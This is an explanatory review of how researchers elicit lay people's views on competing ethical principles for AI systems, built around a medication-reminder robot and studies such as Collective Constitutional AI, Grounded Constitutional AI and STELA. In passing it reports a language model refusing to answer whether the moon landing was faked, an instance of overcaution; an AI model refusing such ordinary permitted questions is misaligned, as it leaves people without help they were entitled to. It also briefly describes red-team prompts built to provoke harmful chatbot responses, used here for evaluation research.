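# Eliciting Competing Ethical Principles for AI Systems from Lay Stakeholders: Methods, Team Design and Pitfalls

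## What lay people are asked, and how ethical principles compete

Value elicitation is any procedure that gets people to state, rank or apply what they think matters in a system's behaviour. With AI systems, it usually means a survey, interview or workshop, often about something engineers are still designing, such as a diagnostic program, a chatbot or a home robot. Participants are often lay stakeholders, people who use the system or are affected by it but have no professional expertise in building it or in ethics. They include patients, for example, and relatives who may never use the system themselves but are affected by what it does.

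Asking lay people whether an AI system should be safe, private, fair and obedient reveals little, because nearly everyone says yes. Researchers learn more by asking what the system should do when it cannot be all of these at once. Only a few small studies have had lay people discuss such conflicts about AI, so advice on how to run the discussion relies on research about small groups and public deliberation (discussion in which people hear information and reasons before giving a considered judgement).

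### The medication example

*EETAS* (Menon, Carta and Foerster, 2022) describes a team workshop procedure from the University of Hertfordshire. The procedure's sample principles include "system obeys human commands" and "system promotes human long-term health". These conflict in the paper's example of an assistive robot in a private home, whose tasks include reminding its user to take medication. One day the user doesn't want to take the medication and tells the robot not to remind them. Staying silent would satisfy the first principle but fail the second, and reminding the user anyway would do the reverse.

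A scenario is a short, concrete situation in which the system must act and at least two principles conflict. It forces an ethical trade-off, a choice in which serving one principle more means serving another less.

Robot ethicists have used versions of the case for some time. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) takes one from earlier work by Anderson and colleagues. In this version, the robot detects that a resident has not taken the medicine and has three options, one of which is to give a second reminder. An off-site care worker reviews the robot's records several times a week, so the case also involves privacy. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a review, quotes the same worry about how pushy a robot may become about medication.

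The case is also more complicated than a conflict between two principles. The user presumably agreed to the reminders at some point, so a robot that obeys this morning's command may be going against what the same person wanted last month. The EETAS list has a separate entry for "maintains human autonomy", and it isn't obvious which of the two instructions autonomy favours. The medicine matters too, because skipping insulin is much more dangerous than skipping a vitamin tablet for a day.

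### Values, principles, preferences and requirements

A value, such as health, is the most general statement of what is worth pursuing or protecting. An ethical principle is a general statement of how a system should behave, such as "the system promotes human long-term health". *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a principle as a value in normative form. A preference is what a particular person would choose among the available options, such as "I'd rather it kept quiet today". A design requirement is something engineers can build and check. For this robot, one requirement might be that after a refusal it gives one further reminder, then stays silent until the next dose.

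Getting from a value to a system requirement takes several steps, each of which requires judgement. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) gives an example that starts from privacy. In a given setting, stakeholders may take privacy to imply informed consent, and informed consent may become the requirement that users opt in before the system processes their data. These steps are not deductions, because in another setting informed consent might be an inadequate or irrelevant reading of privacy.

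Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, distinguishes three conceptions of privacy, each of which would lead to a different design for a health app. For the robot, privacy as secrecy suggests keeping as little record of the refusal as possible. Privacy as control suggests letting the user decide who sees the record. The third conception allows information to flow only where the setting makes it appropriate, so the doctor might see the refusal but an employer never would. Three people could therefore all rank privacy first and want different robots. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, also treat values as ambiguous, plural and dependent on context, and propose writing them as explicit rules that software can check for conflicts before anyone builds the system.

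### Why a list of principles does not settle the case

Companies, professional bodies and governments published many sets of AI principles in 2017 and 2018, and the sets overlap a good deal. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, argue that this agreement is only a starting point. Their argument is philosophical rather than based on a survey, and it draws on decades of experience with principles in medical ethics.

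A large majority can endorse a principle as general as "the benefit of humanity" because it commits them to almost nothing. Narrower principles do commit people, and these principles conflict. A House of Lords committee held that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Taken literally, that would keep hospitals from using a program that diagnoses disease more accurately than doctors but cannot explain its diagnoses. Groups also interpret the same word differently. Everyone favours fairness, for example, but people disagree deeply about what is fair.

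Whittlestone and colleagues therefore want the field to study tensions, meaning conflicts between important values or goals where it *appears* necessary to give up one to realise the other. Some tensions are strict trade-offs, but others come from the present state of technology or institutions, and a better design might resolve them. The medication case seems to involve both. Suppose the user's doctor has marked which medicines are safe to miss for a day. The robot can then obey the user about those medicines with little risk to health, and the conflict remains only for the others. The doctor's list would be a constraint, that is, a condition on design, setting or users under which people would accept a behaviour they did not at first prefer.

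Making the lists longer and more detailed may not settle the hard cases. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this. AI companies write long specifications of how their language models should behave. The researchers generated more than 300,000 user requests, each setting two legitimate values against each other, and gave them to twelve leading models of the time. The models diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases.

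They then checked the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own published specification. All five failed the check together in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least. When the researchers read cases where all five failed, they found principles in the specification that contradicted each other outright, which suggests that poor training was not the only cause. Any two of the three models used as judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and much of their disagreement came from interpreting the same wording differently. No lay people took part, and language models both wrote the requests and judged the responses. Still, the results are fairly direct evidence that adding detail does not remove the conflicts between principles.

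If the document doesn't specify how to resolve a conflict between principles, developers decide. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) points out that one team may justify its trade-offs by total consequences while another protects whoever would be worst off, so two teams facing the same conflict may build systems that behave differently. The user of the medication robot would probably never learn which approach its developers had taken.

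### Agreement at the top, disagreement below

Lay people also disagree with one another, and a shared first choice can hide this. In *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, Pruski, Woolley and Withers (2025) report an online survey in Wales, open from December 2024 to March 2025. The 309 responses came from 179 members of the public and 130 health professionals who take part in treatment decisions. Respondents ranked ten ethical principles for AI in health care. The two groups largely agreed. Both ranked beneficence (doing good) first, solidarity ninth and environmental impact last.

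Sorting the same answers by attitude to AI reveals disagreement. Respondents who generally opposed AI in health care ranked autonomy first and beneficence sixth. Members of the public who were unsure about AI ranked solidarity above fairness, transparency and dignity. An organiser who compared only patients with staff would have reported a consensus and missed the disagreement within both groups.

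The finding needs careful interpretation because only 31 people were opposed, 8 of them professionals. Respondents were volunteers, and 46% of the public sample came from the Cardiff area, which has about 16% of the Welsh population. The researchers ran no significance tests on the rankings. Even with a larger sample, a ranking of abstract principles wouldn't show what people want a system to do. Someone who ranks beneficence first, for example, may still want the robot to be quiet when told.

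Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) come closer to that question in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*. They had 1,649 US adults choose between two courses of action in ten conflicts among five values. One of the conflicts closely resembles the medication case. After a bad day at work, a user with limited savings and no new job asks an AI system for a letter of resignation effective immediately. Participants chose whether the system should write the letter or first walk the user through the consequences.

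Across the ten conflicts, safety came first for 32.6% of participants, honesty for 22.6%, autonomy for 19.2%, helpfulness for 18.1% and equity for 7.6%. But the average profile was nearly flat, with about equal weight on four of the five values. The aggregation rule used to combine people's answers into one result therefore determines whether their disagreement is visible.

These percentages describe an online sample that the researchers balanced by political identity, not the US population. Each value also appeared in only four of the ten conflicts, so different stories might well have put some people in a different group. It seems safer to conclude that no single value has majority support than to rely on any of the individual percentages.

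### Why ask lay people, and the case against it

Lay people know things designers don't, which is one reason to ask them. *EHAZOP* (2024), which proposes a procedure for spotting ethical hazards in assistive robots, notes that people may expect more privacy, autonomy and transparency at home than in a hospital or care facility. *Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots* (Menon, Carta and colleagues, 2023) gives examples that designers could easily miss. A user may want privacy in the bathroom, where the floor is slippery and help matters most. A user whose robot fetches everything on request may, over the years, become less able to do so themselves.

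Aizenberg and van den Hoven discuss a robot that lifts patients out of bed. An engineer sees a lifting task, but the patient and the nurse may also see a moment that builds trust. Whether patients are honest about their symptoms and take their medication depends partly on that trust. These examples and arguments are plausible, but they do not measure how much designers learn by asking.

The other reason is that people have a claim to be heard. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) argues that in a liberal democracy a policy's legitimacy depends on the public having a role in shaping it, and that matching public preferences counts somewhat in a policy's favour. *What Do We Want From AI?* (John Nelson, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) adds that experts cannot work out in advance what goals citizens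 will have.

The democratic argument fits regulation better than it fits a private firm's robot, because a manufacturer is not a legislature. For the robot, a person's claim to a say rests more naturally on being affected by it, so the person whose medication is involved has a stronger claim than a passer-by.

An old and serious objection to all this is that opinion cannot replace ethical reasoning. The philosopher John Harris raised it against the Moral Machine, a website that collected some 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. He called the work "useless" and the idea of settling such matters by individual preference "outrageous in the extreme".

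Savulescu and colleagues, who do not share Harris's conclusion, give reasons to worry about relying on lay people's moral views. We now regard as prejudice many views about women or race that were once almost universal. Moral Machine participants tended to spare people of high social status over people of low status. People's mood and the way a question is framed can change their answers to such dilemmas. Majority rule also exposes minorities to whatever the majority wants.

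*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that observed facts, including facts about people's values, matter in ethical reasoning but do not justify a conclusion by themselves, and that treating them as if they did commits the naturalistic fallacy. Van de Poel makes the same point about design, noting that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or sex, but that this does not make discrimination a value to build in.

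The objection applies to building the winning answer directly into the machine, but not to using people's answers as evidence for a decision that somebody still has to make and defend. Savulescu and colleagues want public attitudes to be part of a deliberative process aimed at coherence between attitudes, behaviour and ethical principles. They would give those attitudes more weight where reasonable people disagree than where ethicists have reached consensus.

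Leaving everything to experts would not avoid these problems, they add, because moral theories conflict, and philosophers also rely on intuitions and are swayed by framing. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the Moral Machine researchers call the role of their own data "modest yet valuable" and oppose coding the preferences into cars. For example, the public largely favoured sparing children over the elderly, but a German expert commission rejected any discrimination by age. Policymakers may side with the commission, but knowing the public's preference, they can expect to have to explain that decision.

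Suppose four in five participants say the robot should obey and drop the reminder. That is good evidence that they would find constant nagging unacceptable, but it does not show that silence is right when the medicine is insulin. The participants' reasons would help more than the count, because "I know which ones I can skip" and "it's none of the robot's business" would lead to different designs.

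This reply also lets whoever weighs the evidence discard the inconvenient parts. The obvious safeguard is to write down beforehand what would count as a good reason for setting an answer aside.

### What the organiser has to decide

In Van de Poel's account of the design process, elicitation belongs to the first phase, before anyone fixes requirements or tests a prototype. An organiser's own decisions come in roughly this order:

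1. Which design decision the answers will inform, who will take it, and on what grounds that person may overrule the participants.
2. Whether people answer alone or discuss the matter in groups.
3. If they discuss, what happens in the session, step by step.
4. Whom to invite, and how to mix them into teams, a team being the small group that talks together at one table or in one online room.
5. How many people to put in each team.
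6. Which conflicts between principles to put in front of people, and whether to record their views before as well as after.
7. How the facilitator, who runs the session without arguing for an answer, will keep a few confident talkers from settling it for everyone.
8. How to combine the answers, and how to turn the result into requirements that engineers can build and check.

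## Methods in which people answer alone

Pruski and colleagues in Wales and Mitic and colleagues in the United States had each participant answer alone, online. This is a cheap way to hear from hundreds or thousands of people, and it keeps confident talkers from swaying others. What researchers learn depends mostly on the task they set. If participants never have to give anything up, researchers learn little about conflicts between principles, however large the sample.

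| Method | What the person does | What comes out | Does it force a choice between principles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance rating | Marks each principle on a scale | An average score for each principle | No |
| Ranking, or picking best and worst | Orders principles, or picks the most and least important from small sets | An order of priority | Yes, but only between abstract words |
| Paired choice | Picks one of two actions in a short story | A rule, or a model of each person's choices | Yes |
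| Participatory value evaluation | Buys design features on a limited budget | Preferred designs, with written reasons | Yes, because the money runs out |
| Voting on statements | Agrees, disagrees or passes, and may add statements | A list of widely accepted statements | No |
| Interview or written reasons | Explains what matters and why | Principles drafted by software | Only if the questions involve a conflict |

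### Ratings and rankings

In an importance rating, a person reads a principle, usually with a one- or two-sentence definition, and rates it on a scale that runs up to "extremely important". The researcher then averages the ratings. People rate each principle separately, so someone who cares about both privacy and safety can give both the top rating without saying which should take priority when the two conflict.

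Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, combined ratings with two harder tasks in a single survey, so their results show how much the task affects people's answers. Their list of 12 values included safety, privacy, fairness and autonomy, which came from published AI guidelines, and performance, which the researchers added because it is a central value in AI research and development. Pilot tests showed that people did not understand "non-maleficence" and "beneficence" well, so the researchers replaced them with "safety" and "social good". They also wrote "human autonomy" instead of "autonomy" to avoid confusion with autonomous cars and robots.

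Three US groups took part: 743 people matched to the census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and 175 AI practitioners. After the researchers removed everyone who failed more than one attention check, 516, 607 and 140 remained. Each person first picked the five most important of the 12 values. They then read about four systems, including a clinic's program for predicting disease and a streaming company's film recommender. For these systems, they rated seven values and said what developers should do in five conflicts between values.

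In the rating task, people rated nearly everything as important. The baseline in the researchers' statistical model is a white man from the census-matched sample judging a bank's loan program. On what seems to be a scale from 0 to 1, the baseline ratings for privacy, safety, performance, accountability, fairness and transparency are all between 0.77 and 0.83. These scores are so close that they barely help the bank's developers decide which of the six to prioritize. Only autonomy is clearly lower, at 0.62.

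Asking people to pick five of the 12 values separated the values better. In the census-matched sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. This difference is a reason not to let developers guess what the public would say, though most of these practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter and may not be typical of their profession.

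The conflict task was the most informative. All three groups favoured safety over autonomy and over transparency, and majorities put privacy above performance and fairness. But the census-matched sample split almost evenly between fairness and performance. That choice also depended on the system, which a single ranking for all AI systems would have hidden. People favoured performance for the clinic and the film recommender, and fairness for the bank and for a company that targets advertisements.

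Even the conflict questions were rather abstract. In the question about safety and autonomy, participants read that reducing risks may require limiting people's choices and control, then said which value the developers should prioritise. They were not told how large the risk was or how much control people would lose, so someone who answered "safety" might have been picturing a second medication reminder or a locked front door. Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore how different groups understood the values and recommend adding interviews or focus groups.

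A ranking prevents people from putting everything at the top, but ordering a long list is hard. Some researchers therefore use best-worst scaling, in which people see a few items at a time and pick only the most and least important. Fernholz, Ermakova and colleagues (2024) chose this method in *User-driven prioritization of ethical principles for artificial intelligence systems* because people may easily call every ethical principle most important. Each participant read about one of four uses of AI (hiring, predictive policing, driverless vehicles or hospital delivery robots) and then worked through 11 sets of five principles.

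The sets follow a balanced design. Each of the 11 principles appears in five sets, with four others each time, and every pair appears together in exactly two sets. No principle therefore has the advantage of being compared with less popular ones more often. The simplest score for a principle is the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst.

The researchers surveyed people in Germany during 2021, recruiting them through social networks and university contacts. Of the 457 who started, 225 finished. Some of the others may have stopped because of the 22 questions about abstract statements.

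Best-worst scaling ranks principles by importance but doesn't show how important any of them is in absolute terms. Some principle has to come last, even if people consider it essential, and the method would still produce a winner if people cared about none of them. Like the Welsh ranking, the order also doesn't show what people want a system to do in a particular case.

### Paired choices and the rules software learns from them

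In a paired choice, a short story replaces the abstract words, and the person picks one of two possible actions. Software can use many such choices to learn a rule that reproduces them, then apply the rule to situations nobody has judged.

Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, proposed a procedure of this kind and explained it with a medication robot. Their robot has reminded a patient, the patient refuses, and the robot must either accept the refusal or contact the doctor. The procedure runs as follows:

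1. Experts list the duties at stake. Here these are to minimise harm, maximise benefit and maximise autonomy.
2. They give each action a whole number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.
3. They write stories that cover the combinations of interest, and members of the public choose an action in each.
4. The majority's choice in each story counts as the preferable action.
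5. Software subtracts the scores of the rejected action from those of the preferred one. It then searches for thresholds that all these differences meet and that none of the reversed differences meet.

The paper gives an example of a rule that might come out:

*Contact the doctor if Δharm ≥ 1, or if Δbenefit ≥ 2 and Δautonomy ≥ −1.*

Each Δ is the score for contacting the doctor minus the score for accepting the refusal, and a higher harm score means that the action prevents more harm. If the medicine prevents harm, contacting the doctor might score +1 on harm and −1 on autonomy, while accepting the refusal might score −1 on harm and +1 on autonomy. Δharm is then 2, so the robot contacts the doctor. Now suppose the medicine only relieves symptoms, and the same scores apply to benefit instead of harm. Δbenefit is 2, which is enough, but Δautonomy is −2, which is below the threshold of −1,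 so the robot accepts the refusal.

The rule is only an illustration, since nobody surveyed the public about this robot. But it shows that a learned rule, unlike a ranking, can give autonomy priority in some circumstances and not in others.

The researchers ran a test with real answers, using 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars. About 1,200 people had given some 15,500 responses to these dilemmas. Most respondents were men in their 20s or 30s who had been to college. In each dilemma the car must either continue or swerve, and the pedestrians differ in number, sex, age and whether they are crossing legally. In every dilemma, the majority spared the people crossing legally. In one, they saved one boy who was crossing legally rather than two girls who were not.

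Paired choices typically fail by stripping out context, as the case of the two girls shows. Respondents couldn't ask why the girls were in the road or whether the car could brake. The learning step discards more information, because the software treats a majority of 51% like one of 95%. It also treats each answer as settled, although people who face the same question again sometimes answer differently.

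The rule can include only duties that the experts have listed. If they leave privacy off the list for the medication robot, the public's answers can't add it, however many people respond. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that such choices are often biased and can greatly influence the outcome. They suggest that citizens could help choose the features, with experts screening their suggestions, but leave the design of that stage to later work.

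They claim that one advantage of learned rules is that people can read them. Reading them is worthwhile, because the rule in their paper seems to be wrong. It accepts an action that scores up to 3 points *worse* on legality, which excludes nothing in these 16 dilemmas, yet they summarize the policy as sparing the legal over the illegal. The worked table behind the rule appears to contain made-up answers from an earlier example instead of the public's answers.

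In this procedure the majority settles each story before any learning begins. Other researchers learn from each person separately and combine the results later. According to Awad and colleagues, Noothigattu and colleagues used people's choices between a few options to learn each person's ranking of all the options. A voting rule then combined the rankings to decide new dilemmas. Freedman and colleagues learned from participants how much weight to give to different kinds of kidney patient, and used the weights to choose between equally good sets of donor matches. In the WeBuildAI framework, models learned from stakeholders also vote.

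Keeping people separate for longer means that someone outvoted in one story still has a say in the next, and it lets an organiser see where the individual models disagree. The drawback is that a model's decisions now count as a person's votes on cases that the person never saw. Before relying on these votes, an organiser should show people some of their model's decisions and ask whether they agree.

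### Spending a limited budget

In participatory value evaluation, each person chooses how to improve a design on a budget too small to improve everything. Researchers developed the method to assess government policies, and the Dutch government has used it for decisions on COVID-19, transport and flood protection. *Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues, 2024) applied it to two military systems in a survey of 1,980 Australians, weighted to match the population by age, gender and education.

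The two systems were a submarine that finds and detonates underwater mines on its own and a drone that drops bombs. Participants read how the basic version of each worked and could then add features, each with a price and a brief explanation of its advantages and disadvantages. For the submarine, they moved four sliders, one each for human control, sensitivity, reliability and Australian self-sufficiency. For the drone, they chose from seven features, such as video recordings of bombings or a human to assist with decisions. They also explained their choices in writing.

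The budget covered at most about a quarter of the options, and participants could not submit a design that exceeded it. This limit forced trade-offs between values, because money spent on extra sensors, for example, could not also pay for human supervision. Without it, a participant could move all four sliders to the maximum, and the task would be little more than an importance rating.

Before the design task, the researchers had asked directly about autonomous systems that can detect and strike a target. 54% supported developing them and 33% did not, although most of those opponents would accept systems that were better at it than humans. The designs revealed much more variety than this question did. The researchers used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar choices, and it found three groups for the drone:

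- In the largest group, with 58% of participants, nobody paid for human assistance with decisions, although 30% of the group opposed autonomous systems.
- In a group of 23%, everybody bought an emergency communication system, and 42% bought human assistance.
- In the remaining 19%, 99% bought human assistance.

For the submarine, 31% left human control at the lowest setting and 61% raised it by one step. In their written reasons, many participants said that human control mattered less deep underwater, where a mistake would probably hurt nobody, than for bombs dropped where people live. Importance ratings leave out this context. The comparison between the two systems is only suggestive, since the features and how they were chosen also differed.

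The typical failure of this method is that participants buy a feature for a reason other than the value researchers assigned to it in advance. In this study, experts had linked the video recordings to accountability and accuracy. Although 40% of participants bought the recordings, few mentioned accountability. More often they wanted to settle disputes about what had happened or to improve the drone. Someone who saw only the purchases would have reported strong support for accountability. The written reasons prevented this mistake, so organisers shouldn't treat them as optional.

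Prices also affect what people choose. Only 1% of participants chose the highest level of human control for the submarine, which may reflect that level's price as much as its importance. Another 9% improved almost nothing, perhaps because they had trouble with the sliders or weren't taking the task seriously.

Participatory value evaluation is also better suited to conflicts over limited resources, such as which safeguards a manufacturer should build first, than to conflicts between two actions. Sensors and human supervision compete in this task because both cost money, and a larger budget would cover both. The medication robot cannot both stay silent and remind its user, whatever the budget. For conflicts of that kind, an organiser needs paired choices or a similar method.

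### Voting on short statements

All the methods so far start from a list that somebody else has written. In statement voting, each person votes "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on a series of short statements, and can also add statements for others to vote on.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) used this method to train a language model. They built on Constitutional AI, a technique in which a model learns a written list of principles, called a constitution, by judging which of two responses fits a principle better. The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models with its own constitution, and the researchers wanted to know what would change if the public wrote one.

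Collective Constitutional AI recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but admitted only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI. Voting began with 21 example statements. Participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement of their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

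The researchers removed or rewrote statements that were duplicates, offensive, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275. They removed a demand that the AI report illegal activity, on the grounds that the model had no means of doing so. That technical objection is reasonable, but the removal kept a view about what AI should do out of the constitution.

To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and scored a statement highly only if both groups tended to agree with it. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, then merged similar statements into a public constitution of 75 principles. The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often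 described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but the model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, that model explained why the evidence shows that it was real, while the other refused to answer.

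The model trained with public input matched Americans' answers to political survey questions slightly less well than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points in every political group. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the principles about impartiality. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. The models' harm ratings differed by 22 points, a gap that was only just significant, but the paper labels this measure inconsistently, so it's unclear which model did better.

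These results are dated, since the models are from 2023. The experiment showed that developers can turn public votes into training material with little loss of ability. It provides much less evidence about what people want when principles conflict, because the method selects for agreement. Two of the 21 example statements did take sides in a conflict, but neither is among the 75 principles. One put the common good above individual preferences, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare.

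The constitution does include a principle of respecting human autonomy and another against allowing a person to come to harm through inaction. The two can conflict in the medication case, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. In a later stress test by Zhang and colleagues, leading models often diverged when two legitimate values conflicted, which suggests that the outcome can be hard to predict.

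### Interviews and written reasons

Votes, ratings and choices record what a person wants but not why, which *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) considers a basic defect. Such data don't show whether someone puts a career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. Rankings also make a reasoned dispute between two groups about free speech look like a difference in taste. The paper criticises principles written as free text too, because they lack the structure to help a system apply them to new cases. It calls for richer models that record how a person's values relate to their reasons, but acknowledges that such models are still mostly theoretical.

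A chatbot can interview people about their reasons, as in moral graph elicitation. It can ask follow-up questions, which a fixed questionnaire mostly can't, and it can interview thousands of people. In the medication case, it could ask someone who wants silence whether their answer would change if the medicine were insulin. But the chatbot's questions and summaries also influence what people say. A tired participant may approve a tidy summary that goes beyond what they meant, so an organiser should keep the full conversations and have someone check a sample of the summaries against them.

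*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) works from reasons that people had already written. An older technique, Inverse Constitutional AI, has a language model guess the principles behind people's choices between two chatbot responses, and the guess can be wrong. In an example from *Beyond Preferences*, a user types the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both responses ask for clarification. The person judging them preferred the longer one and wrote that the shorter one sounded a little snarky. A language model given only the choice might conclude that people like detail.

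The Grounded Constitutional AI method uses two kinds of text: reasons people gave for preferring one response to another, and survey answers about how AI should behave in general. A language model rewrites each text as one or more principles, software groups similar principles, and the language model summarises the central ones in each group. The researchers score the results and keep the best from each kind of text, which in this study produced a constitution of 10 principles.

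They tested it on 101 people. Of the 51 who compared whole constitutions, 41 personally preferred the new one to one made with the older technique, and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States. The other 50 rated individual principles without seeing the full lists. They showed no significant preference for either constitution's principles, and their ratings differed significantly on only one of seven quality measures, fairness, where the older technique's principles scored higher. Asking people to approve one principle at a time may therefore produce a different result from showing them the whole list.

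The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using reasons, because half of the new constitution came from the general survey answers, which the older technique did not use. Those answers mention safety, fairness and ethics far more often than the reasons do, and every participant comment that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution. The survey answers may therefore account for much of the new constitution's success.

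The researchers also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution and gave both versions 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. They coded the responses themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of those from the version trained on the new constitution, compared with 37% from the other. The two versions scored about the same on standard tests of knowledge and bias.

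The main weakness is that the people who supplied the reasons never saw the resulting principles. Bell and colleagues say that the output is only a candidate, and that stakeholders should discuss and ratify it before anyone uses it to train a model. Written reasons also reveal trade-offs only if the question contains one, because someone may otherwise explain very well why they prefer one response without mentioning what they would give up for it.

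### Choosing a method for a particular decision

For the medication robot, an organiser might begin with statement voting or open questions to find concerns the designers have missed. Importance ratings can help shorten a long list of principles, but they shouldn't decide between those that remain. The main task would be paired choices, with stories that vary how dangerous a missed dose is, what the user agreed to earlier and who would learn of the refusal. For each choice, the organiser should ask for a reason and offer an option such as "neither of these", so that people can propose a condition instead of picking the less bad action. The organiser could also use DEETAS, a digital version of the EETAS workshop for people working alone.

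No study compares these methods on the same people and the same conflict in a way that would show which is best, so the case for this combination rests on the weaknesses of each method rather than on proof that the combination works. Participants who answer alone also have only their own knowledge and experience to draw on. Someone who has never cared for a person with diabetes may not realise what a missed dose of insulin can do, and won't hear it from another participant. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting participants deliberate with one another, instead of only submitting statements and voting, could produce a more reflective public view.

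## Methods in which people discuss in groups

People in a group can draw on one another's experience and suggest conditions that a questionnaire didn't offer. They also have to give reasons to people who disagree. However, group discussions are harder to run at a large scale, and three of the AI studies below involved between 12 and 44 people. Members also influence one another, so the opinions of six people at one table aren't independent.

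The methods differ mainly in what the group has to produce. A group that has to make a decision usually can't avoid a conflict between principles, as it could if it only had to comment.

### Filling in an ethical matrix

An ethical matrix is a table with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each principle, such as wellbeing, autonomy or justice. Each cell holds that stakeholder's main need under that principle. Ben Mepham devised the matrix for questions in bioethics, such as the effects of new technology on food and farming. *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems* (Muhlenbach, 2020) applies it to AI.

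A small matrix for the medication robot might look like this. The entries are illustrations, not answers from real people.

| | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Takes the doses that matter | Can refuse a reminder without the robot reporting it | Gets equally good help with a strong accent or poor hearing |
| Relative | Can stop worrying about missed doses | Decides how much of the care to take on | Doesn't become the unpaid substitute when the robot goes quiet |
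| Care worker | Doesn't discover too late that someone is ill | Can judge when to step in | Doesn't take the blame for a refusal that the robot kept private |

Once the cells are full, the group looks for pairs of entries that one robot cannot satisfy. Some are in a single row, such as the user's need for the medicine and their right to refuse a reminder. Others are in different rows, such as the user's wish to keep the refusal private and the care worker's need to know about it. Surveys easily miss this second kind of conflict because they tend to ask everyone what the robot should do for the user and leave out what the relative or the care worker stands to lose.

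Muhlenbach's example is a music-streaming service for independent artists. Artists want the same chance of being recommended however popular they are, and listeners want recommendations that suit their tastes. The designers compromised by recommending music at a moderate distance from what a listener already likes. A fan of trip hop might get dub but not hard rock, and the distance shrinks if the listener complains. One cell is marked "Not concerned", because an independent label often specialises in one genre and has no stake in diversity. Organisers should allow such answers, or people will invent needs to fill the cells.

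Muhlenbach hopes for designs that respect every value at once. Looking for one is a good way to start, but the matrix has no step for settling a conflict if none is found. The method's characteristic failure is that a group can fill in nine sensible cells without choosing anything. The robot's designers could look for a middle course, such as having it give one more reminder and then stay silent. But if the medicine is insulin and the user still refuses, somebody has to decide which cell takes priority.

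Choosing the columns is difficult too. Muhlenbach suggests starting with the ten values in the Montréal Declaration, a Canadian set of AI principles, and replacing those that don't fit. With four stakeholders, that makes 40 cells, probably too many for one evening. Muhlenbach also recommends including stakeholders who cannot speak for themselves, such as animals. For the robot, an obvious example is a user with advanced dementia, whose row someone else would have to fill in. Muhlenbach mentions a published protocol for matrix workshops but doesn't report holding one for the music service, so the paper illustrates the format without testing it on lay people.

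### Reacting to examples of a system's behaviour

A group can also start with examples of what a system does and derive a rule from them. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) did this with chatbots. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, recruited 44 people from four US communities with a history of marginalisation: 12 women, 12 Southeast Asian people, 11 African Americans and 9 Latina/o/x people. The participants met online in eight groups of four to six, two for each community. Each group met for 90 minutes with a professional moderator, and each person received $150.

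Experts listed themes in hateful or demeaning speech about each community. The researchers then used one chatbot to provoke another into conversations on these themes. They picked six to ten conversations for each session, looking for borderline cases that would start a discussion. Participants first read the conversations alone, rated how appropriate the chatbot's responses were on a seven-point scale, and explained their ratings. The group then discussed each conversation, and members rated it again without seeing one another's ratings. In the first of each community's two sessions, the moderator also asked what was missing, and the researchers used the answers to choose examples for the second.

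In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about scholarships for a doctorate. The user has worked as a software engineer for five years, so the chatbot replies that they no longer count as underprivileged. One participant pointed out that the chatbot was drawing a conclusion from very little information. Another thought it should have admitted that it couldn't judge and sent the user to someone who could. A designer can act on either comment, whereas a low rating alone wouldn't show what to change.

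Two researchers turned such comments into rules. For example, when someone complained that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They then merged similar rules from different groups, which left 38. Outside experts checked the wording against the participants' comments.

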